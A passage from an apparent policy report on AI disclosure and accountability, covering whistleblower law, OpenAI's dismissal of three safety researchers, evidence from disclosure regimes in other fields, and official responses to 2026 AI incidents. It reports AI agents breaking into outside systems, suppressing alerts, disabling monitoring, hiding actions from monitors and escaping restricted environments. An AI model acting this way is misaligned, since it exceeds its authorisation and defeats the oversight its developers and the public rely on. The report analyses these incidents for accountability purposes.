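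However, these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears that the company has hidden a dangerous test result would have to rely on other laws. The list of people an employee may report to also excludes journalists and outside evaluators.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They would have six years to file a claim but, unlike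 some people who report securities fraud, wouldn't receive a reward. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November.

A House draft from June 2026 would also establish whistleblower protections. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that the same draft would override state laws on model development for three years, so whether employees in California would be better off may depend on the details.

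A legal right to report something doesn't guarantee that an employee will keep their job. In July 2026, Grassley wrote to Meta about an allegation that it had dismissed two people after they helped a Senate investigation into child safety. His letter, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), describes their disclosures to Congress as lawful and mentions a claim that both had consistently received exemplary performance reviews. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies.

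### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of a leak investigation at OpenAI. On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and that month its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt, who was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. On some of the phones, the investigators found that the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three researchers.

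OpenAI says it fired them for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also said its investigation had found a more serious breach than the researchers described, but did not say what it was, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

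Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that people were losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

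Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied he had leaked its intellectual property. He had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't see. He says he removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem.

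All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI says it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't its only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security precaution. They are also a convenient way to destroy evidence, so outsiders can't infer much from their use.

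The public can't tell which side is right. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* is critical of OpenAI but accepts that legal, ethical or practical constraints might prevent the company from sharing good reasons for the firings, if it had any. Such constraints would explain its public silence, but they explain less well why the researchers themselves never received a written explanation, if their account is accurate.

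SB 53 might only partly protect Korbak and Balesni. Both could argue that their jobs involved managing the relevant risks, and the law could protect their warnings to managers if those warnings concerned a catastrophic danger. It would probably not protect their conversations with METR and Greenblatt, because neither is on its list of recipients. OpenAI could therefore argue that it fired them for those conversations, not for any protected warnings.

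The dismissals may discourage other employees whether or not OpenAI was justified. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it too. The three asked OpenAI in an open letter to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

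Anthropic has since made the rules for its own staff clearer. In October, it agreed to give METR's people "employee-like access" and told employees to share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures (the models' internal designs). Korbak and Balesni feared that changes in architecture would make models harder to monitor, so this exception might keep METR's evaluators from hearing about one of the most important developments.

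### What happened after the dismissals

The three researchers had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. OpenAI kept those ties, and METR, which had by then hired Greenblatt, was one of the four organisations in its November agreements. But Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the programme's conditions unacceptable.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what the three fired employees had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November but, as members of the minority party, could not compel OpenAI to respond.

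Their letter also repeated a more damaging story from *The New York Times*, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers wrote that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the letter, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from the same congressman, Greg Casar, in August.

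METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate OpenAI's safeguards, so their report did not cover them. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the records, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. If that was a fair test, it supports the employees' view that better monitoring could have made a difference.

### Victims and reporters

An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems leaves evidence the developer doesn't control. This evidence let Hugging Face reveal the July attack before OpenAI did. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face also published its own technical timeline on 27 July. The public therefore did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's version. Reuters later reported that the agents had also compromised a client of another technology firm, Modal.

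Hugging Face is a technology company with engineers who could recognise and investigate an attack. Other victims may not notice one, or may mistake it for the work of an ordinary criminal, and would then have to wait for the developer to tell them. Australia learned only after a delay that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. KJZZ reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its agents' activities and notifying organisations whose systems they affected. Until OpenAI notifies an organisation, the people whose data is in the affected systems may have no reason to ask questions.

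Reporters can bring information out sooner. Google confirmed an intrusion involving Gemini after a newspaper had reported it. The press was also first to reveal the dismissals at OpenAI, before the researchers published their letter, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A newspaper can combine what several people know and give the company a reason to respond, even if no law requires a response.

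A reporter who relies on confidential sources may be wrong, and readers can't check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called The Information's report about Astra "confused". An outsider would need to see the model's design to judge whether he was right. The report led OpenAI to look for leakers instead of publishing the design.

### What each source is good for

| Source | What it can reveal | How reliable it is | Who bears the cost |
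|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of public products | Flaws in released models, and occasionally some training data | High if others can repeat the test before the model changes | Researchers, who may lose their accounts or face legal threats |
| Article 40 | How large platforms affect their users | Good if the platform supplies complete data | Researchers, who may wait a long time, and platforms, which must prepare the data |
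| Employees | Internal decisions, ignored warnings and unreleased models | First-hand, but often partial and hard to check | The employee, who may lose a job, money or a career |
| Victims of an AI agent | What the agent did to their systems | Good on the damage, weaker on the cause | The victim |
| The press | Whatever sources know and will share | Varies, and improves when documents or a company confirm the story | Mainly the sources |

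Researchers who test public products produce the evidence that is easiest to check, but they can't test a model before its release. Victims can expose an unreleased model only after it has harmed them. Employees are the best source on what is happening inside a company before anyone gets hurt, and they take the greatest personal risk.

Several of these sources together can reveal much more than any one of them. OpenAI would have had less reason to explain the July attack so soon without Hugging Face. If employees had not given warnings and reporters had not written about them, the public might still think that nobody had seen the problem coming.

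Future incidents may leave less evidence. If a model speeds up dangerous research inside a company without touching anyone else's systems, no victim will announce it, and customers won't be able to test the model. Employees would then be almost the only people who could tell outsiders without the company's permission. A law that protects them only when they speak to officials would be little help to an evaluator who wanted to question them.

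## When has disclosure changed institutions in other fields?

Most rules requiring AI developers to disclose information are too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Governments have required other organisations to publish information for much longer, and researchers have studied whether this led factories to pollute less, clinics to treat patients better or voters to reject corrupt politicians. Sometimes it did, but often little changed, even when the information was accurate and people cared about the subject.

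### How disclosure is supposed to work

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes an "action cycle" that begins when a law makes an organisation publish facts about itself. People notice the facts, understand them and change a decision, such as where to eat or which shares to buy. The organisation then notices the change in behaviour, works out why, and improves. The results of a disclosure law are much harder to predict than those of a pollution limit, because the organisation decides how to respond.

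People are most likely to use information that fits into the way they already make decisions. Since the late 1990s, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window, where customers see it as they choose where to eat. Fung and colleagues contrast this with American attempts to publish data on medical errors. Often only an expert can tell an error from bad luck, few people witness the error, and patients usually choose a hospital on their doctor's advice or because their insurance covers it.

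The restaurant grades became the standard example of successful disclosure. In 2003, the economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. But in 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found the same drop in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Customers and restaurants may still have responded to the grades, but the evidence that they reduced illness is now weak.

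For Fung and colleagues, a disclosure policy has effects if it changes how people or organisations behave, but it is effective only if the change serves the policy's purpose. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of nutrition labels, which officials introduced to reduce heart disease and cancer. Many shoppers used them to lose weight instead, and some cut calories without cutting the saturated fat that worried the officials.

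Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, is more sceptical that disclosure changes institutions. He calls transparency "clear" if it gives people reliable information about how an institution behaves, and "opaque" if the information released doesn't reveal this. Accountability is "soft" if the institution has to answer for its actions, and "hard" if it also faces consequences. An AI company that published fifty pages of test scores but left out its staff's warnings would be offering opaque transparency. If its chief executive then had to answer a senator's questions, that would be soft accountability, and a fine would be hard accountability. Fox also points out that exposure relies on shame, so it has little effect on those who feel none.

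Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, whose work Rieder and Hofmann drew on, argue in *Seeing without knowing* (2018) that people who can see a system may still be unable to understand or govern it. One of the ten limitations of transparency they list is that it can be disconnected from power. People who see wrongdoing but can't act on it may become more cynical.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made a similar criticism of audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). An organisation's work is often difficult to check directly, so auditors check the systems that control it. Managers learn to produce the records that auditors want to see, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures everyone whether or not the work has improved. An auditor in Illinois, for example, could confirm that an AI company had held every safety meeting its framework promised without learning whether the meetings made any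 model safer.

### Toxic chemicals and honest auditors

In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later, the US Congress required American factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures every year in the Toxics Release Inventory. The disclosure law doesn't limit the releases.

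Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999. Investors seem to have been part of the reason. In a 1995 study of 436 companies, the economist James Hamilton found that they lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the figures. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares had fallen most then cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry. Some managers acted before investors reacted. In 1988, around the time the first reports were due, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its air emissions by 90%.

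It is hard to say how much of the 45% was due to disclosure, because there was no comparison group of similar factories that didn't have to report, and Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990. The factories also produced the figures themselves, often by estimating instead of measuring. Fung and colleagues write that the Inventory led manufacturers to reduce their releases overall, but that some only changed their estimating methods or definitions. Others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic.

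In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large reductions that companies reported. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many large sets of real figures, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, but invented numbers tend not to follow this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not follow it. The Inventory probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the companies claimed.

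The evidence from drinking water is better because researchers could compare suppliers under different disclosure rules. American water suppliers have to tell their customers about violations of safety standards, and the larger ones have to mail customers a report every year. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations at the larger ones by 30% to 44%. Customers generally can't switch water companies, so disclosure can sometimes work even when people have no choice of product. The suppliers may have feared complaints or local politicians.

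Outside auditors can also produce unreliable reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. At about half of them, randomly assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

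The experiment suggests that audits can work, but it also gives reason to doubt Illinois's plan for them, because AI companies there will choose and pay their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat used to.

### Giving citizens the facts

Several researchers have tested whether ordinary people can use information to improve public services. Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson's 2009 study of rural clinics in Uganda is the most famous success. The researchers gave communities report cards on their local clinics, based on surveys of households and the clinics. Local organisations then held meetings where residents and staff first discussed the results separately, then agreed on a shared plan. Some clinics put up suggestion boxes or gave waiting patients numbered cards. After a year, the death rate among young children was about a third lower than in the comparison communities.

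Pia Raffler, Daniel Posner and Doug Parkerson later tested a very similar programme on a much larger scale. A separate project, Transparency for Development, tested a version of the action cycle in Indonesia and Tanzania. Its researchers included Fung, who had helped create the action cycle. Facilitators gave villagers information about the health of mothers and newborn babies, and the villagers designed their own ways to improve it.

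In the first Metaketa project, Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated trials that gave voters information about their politicians, such as how well they had performed or whether they had misused public money. Before they saw the data, the teams agreed on how to combine their results, which made it harder to select only the favorable ones.

| Trial | Design and sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
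| Björkman and Svensson, Uganda | 50 clinics, half of them randomly chosen for report cards and meetings | Child deaths down by about 33%, outpatient visits up by about 20% |
| Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, Uganda | 376 clinics in 16 districts and more than 14,000 households | Slightly better treatment and happier patients, but no effect on child deaths or the number of visits |
| Transparency for Development | 100 villages with the programme and 100 without in each country | No significant effect on the use or content of care, or on how much mothers took part in civic life |
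| Metaketa I | Seven trials planned in six countries, six of them completed | No overall effect on voting, whether the news was good or bad |

Two factors could help explain why the Ugandan trials had such different results. The first trial had only 25 clinics in each group, so its estimate of the effect on child deaths was imprecise and may have been too large. Child mortality in Uganda also fell a lot between the two trials, which left less room for improvement. The second, larger trial is better evidence of what such a programme would do today. It found no sign that citizens had begun to monitor their clinics more closely, so something else must have caused the small improvement in treatment. Staff may have responded to seeing their own results.

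Information did seem to matter in the original programme. In a follow-up, Björkman Nyqvist, Damien de Walque and Svensson (2017) reported that the benefits lasted. They also tested meetings without report cards in other communities and found no improvement. People who didn't know how their clinic compared with others tended to ask for things the staff couldn't provide, such as more money from the government. Those with report cards concentrated on problems that local people could fix.

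In Indonesia and Tanzania, the villagers took part, and most communities tried at least some of their own ideas. A few had real successes. But volunteers can't easily hire a midwife or build a road to the hospital, and most of what they tried was too small to change the care mothers received.

The voter trials seem to have failed at an earlier step, because the information did little to change what voters thought of the politicians. But voters can respond to the right information. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) studied Brazilian towns that the federal government chose by lottery for audits of their spending. When an audit found two corruption violations, publishing it before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, or about 11 points in towns with a local radio station. The audits came from an official body and contained serious news about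 a particular person, and a radio station could repeat them to a whole town shortly before people voted.

### New York's hiring algorithms

The closest precedent for compulsory audits of frontier AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. It covers software that plays a large part in deciding which job applicants or employees advance. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

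The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American officials have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

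Few employers have published an audit or a notice to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The final count was 18 audits and 13 notices, after the researchers verified what the students found and asked employers for corrections. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

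These figures don't show whether the 95% of employers without a posted audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two companies could use identical software, and only one would need an audit because its managers said they gave the score more weight. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, might never have heard of the law, or might be hiding a bad result.

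The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them, which may have been true in every case.

The published audit results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and took it down before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool.

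Employers have a good reason to keep a bad audit private. A published low ratio could be used as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. An employer that publishes nothing risks that fine only if someone notices and complains. The Toxics Release Inventory has a related weakness, but a large chemical plant that filed no report would at least be conspicuous.

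A later search by Gerchick and colleagues had similar results. They spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, although some of that software would fall outside the law. The city doesn't keep a public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced last year's audit with the new one, so the older results disappeared.

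Missing data can also make a ratio look better than it is. Suppose that, in the example above, another 40 applicants didn't state their sex and the tool rejected them all. If 25 of them were women and 15 were men, the true selection rates would be 40/125 for women and 50/115 for men, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.80 to about 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues found that the impact ratios of many audited tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

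The city did little to find out who was breaking the law. New York's state comptroller reviewed the first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same material. City officials had not followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help. The agency relied on complaints, but the city's helpline misdirected 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made about hiring tools.

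The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency contacts them. Lawyers have an interest in making enforcement sound frightening, but employers who once ignored the law may now take it more seriously.

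One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that Local Law 144 had led it to stop using automated tools to fill New York jobs, although it still used them elsewhere. Nobody knows whether this change made hiring fairer for applicants, because human recruiters can be biased too and don't have to publish their impact ratios. The researchers think the law is most likely to change hiring by making employers measure what their tools do.

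Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in employment decisions, and its civil rights law has directly prohibited using AI that has a discriminatory effect in those decisions, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). A worker who learns about a biased tool can therefore cite a rule against the bias itself.

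### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Disclosure is easier to verify for frontier AI than for hiring software. There are only a few frontier developers, and the state laws' computing threshold leaves less room for interpretation than the question of how much weight a manager gives a score. Journalists and researchers can easily check whether each developer has published its safety framework. The duties also fall on the developer, which has the model and its records. In New York, the hiring-software duties fall on employers, who usually rent the software and can't show the auditor how it was made.

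But null compliance could easily return in incident reporting. A company has to judge whether an event "materially increased" catastrophic risk before it knows whether California requires a report. If the state's annual summary mentions no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or whether companies decided theirs didn't count. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by requiring companies to record the incidents they chose not to report and checking a sample of those records.

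Frontier AI still mostly lacks figures that can be compared across companies. Anyone can compare the pounds of lead released by two factories, even if the numbers need checking. There is no equivalent measure for the risk of losing control of a model, and Anthropic's figure for the share of its research led by AI depends on a method that other companies don't use. The new laws specify which subjects developers must cover but largely let them choose the measurements.

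Most people will never read a frontier AI company's risk report, just as most people with savings never read company accounts, but evaluators and reporters can explain what it contains. They could publicize the findings, as local radio did with the Brazilian audits, as long as the companies let them see and publish enough.

It is much less certain that anyone would then act. Business customers can switch suppliers and investors can sell their shares, but they may not want what the policymakers want. A chemical company's customers have no use for its toxic waste, whereas a system card reporting that a model is dangerously good at finding software flaws could attract customers. Disclosure might then encourage a company to build an even more powerful model, much as nutrition labels helped to sell low-fat biscuits that were high in sugar. People who might be harmed by a model without buying it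 would have to rely on courts, regulators or legislators.

Disclosure can help officials use powers they already have. American banks must publish figures on their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Fung and colleagues explain that regulators can consider these figures when deciding whether to let a bank merge with another. A bank that wants to merge therefore has a reason to care about its figures even if none of its customers has read them. The European Commission could use disclosures about an AI model similarly, because it can take the model off the market as a last resort. California officials can't remove a model from the market, but a company's disclosures might help them show that it had broken its own rules.

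An organisation also has to be able to fix the problem at a price it will accept. A clinic can post a duty roster for almost nothing, and a factory that wastes fewer chemicals may save money. An AI developer that learns its models deceive their testers may not know how to stop them, and delaying the next model could cost it billions of dollars in sales. No organisation in the successful cases had to give up that much because of disclosure alone.

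Nobody has run an experiment on whether disclosure makes frontier AI developers behave more safely. One would be hard to design because there are too few developers to divide into two groups, and California's law took effect for all of them on the same day. Researchers could learn more by testing parts of the disclosure system separately. Illinois, for instance, could have a second auditor recheck a random selection of each company's claims, as researchers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. That would at least show whether the first auditor's report was accurate before the public relies on it.

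## What changed after the public learned of the AI incidents of 2026?

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and reports of other incidents followed into the autumn. No one can know what would have happened without this news, but outsiders can ask whether the people who made each later decision relied on public information and whether they could force a company to comply.

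In the table's last column, the evidence is strong if the decision-maker used publicly disclosed facts, and weak if a company had private reasons to do the same thing anyway.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Power used | Did it bind the company? | Evidence that public disclosure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training | Control of its own models | No, it could restart when it liked | Weak |
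| 9 September | Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions | Congressional oversight | No | Strong |
| 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Control of its own models | No | Weak |
| 28 September | The press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Control of its own models | No | Weak |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee held a hearing | Congressional oversight | No | Strong |
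| September or October | California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI | Investigative subpoena | Yes, to provide information | Strong |
| 15 October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Investigative subpoena | Yes, to provide information | Mixed |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits brought a complaint against five AI companies | Right to sue | Only if a court orders it | Strong |
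| 16 November | California sued OpenAI | Right to sue | Only if a court orders it | Strong |

### The companies' own pauses

In August, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the Hugging Face attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. Anthropic, which had found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had also paused some of its riskier training.

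OpenAI knew how good Astra was at hacking without press coverage, but it didn't know about the attack until someone told it. By its own account, it became aware that it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face informed it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Information from an outsider therefore probably affected the August pause, but a private email might have been enough, without any publicity.

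OpenAI paused model training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

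OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed three weeks earlier, so the delay in announcing it was about twice as long as the pause itself. Outsiders who thought the repairs were inadequate had no chance to object beforehand, and no official had to approve the repairs.

OpenAI also decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This may have been the most expensive of the three decisions, but it rested on tests that outsiders hadn't seen. Publicity may have made OpenAI more cautious by making another escape more embarrassing, but the company has published nothing that shows how much weight it gave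 to that risk of embarrassment.

Private findings can also lead to repairs. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes, but if OpenAI is right, outsiders with access improved its security before the public heard about the problem.

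Publicity more plausibly helped get the victims notified. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Once the public knew about one victim, reporters and officials were bound to ask about others, and OpenAI would have had trouble explaining why it hadn't looked for them.

Employees of AI companies also appealed in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter has no legal force, but companies can't easily replace the people who build their models. OpenAI attributed its pauses to incidents and dangerous capabilities, so there is little evidence that the letter caused any of them. Employees' public warnings can still help people with more power. For example, California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI "in the very near term".

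### Questions from Washington

Senator Hawley, a Missouri Republican, gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer his questions. He called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after detecting the agents' behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that other lawmakers sent their own questions. These inquiries were clearly a response to the disclosures, since they asked about an incident the senators had learned of in public. A letter doesn't compel an answer, though a Senate committee can compel one by issuing a subpoena.

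On 30 September, Hawley chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI". Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents are now too fast and too numerous for people to supervise closely, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to tell the public more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Several senators agreed with him. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without consensus on what to do next.

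Hawley has proposed a bill that would make AI companies liable for harm caused by agents they designed recklessly. Users who deployed an agent recklessly would also be liable, and prosecutors could charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and didn't create reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reported around the time of the hearing that it was unclear when he would introduce the bill. He also rejected proposals to exempt AI companies from competition law so they could coordinate, or to let them help write their own rules. An executive who wants an industry-wide slowdown might need the kind of exemption Hawley opposes, so the two sides are still not very close, even though they agree that something must be done.

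The FTC has more immediate power over companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about privacy policies. A source told Axios that the FTC also planned to question the companies' top executives. The companies have to respond or get the demands narrowed. But a subpoena doesn't require them to train models differently, and their answers may stay confidential unless the FTC brings a case.

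The disclosures may only partly explain the subpoenas. Axios reported in September that the FTC's wider inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The incidents probably gave the agency more to ask about, and perhaps more reason to hurry.

The White House also knew about the incidents but declined to impose binding limits. President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, and his administration preferred the voluntary accord that companies signed the day before Hawley's hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, complained that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" by it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which, according to Engadget, was aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation.

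### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco on 16 November. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", and no court had ruled on them when International Business Times UK reported the filing in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

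The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. During the same period, the state alleges, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, broke its internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other people's systems without authorisation.

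The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, an old legal concept that covers harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as air pollution from a factory. The state argues that the testing puts anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value. Courts have varied in how broadly they apply the concept. California courts used it to make former lead paint manufacturers pay to remove hazards from people's homes, but in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance case against opioid makers.

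Bonta has relied on older and much more general laws, which let a judge order a company to change its behaviour. The state can win on either claim without showing that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, and state emergency officials had said that it didn't.

Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI's own disclosures. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited the company's October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited an OpenAI paper from the following month, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state wants the court to compare such admissions with OpenAI's assurances about safety.

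This is some of the clearest evidence that disclosure started a binding process. It also gives companies another reason to write less about dangers, although OpenAI has presented the same reports as proof that it took the problem seriously.

### What the figure of 80 incidents means

The state says in its complaint that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that wasn't previously public. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes a statement in which Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

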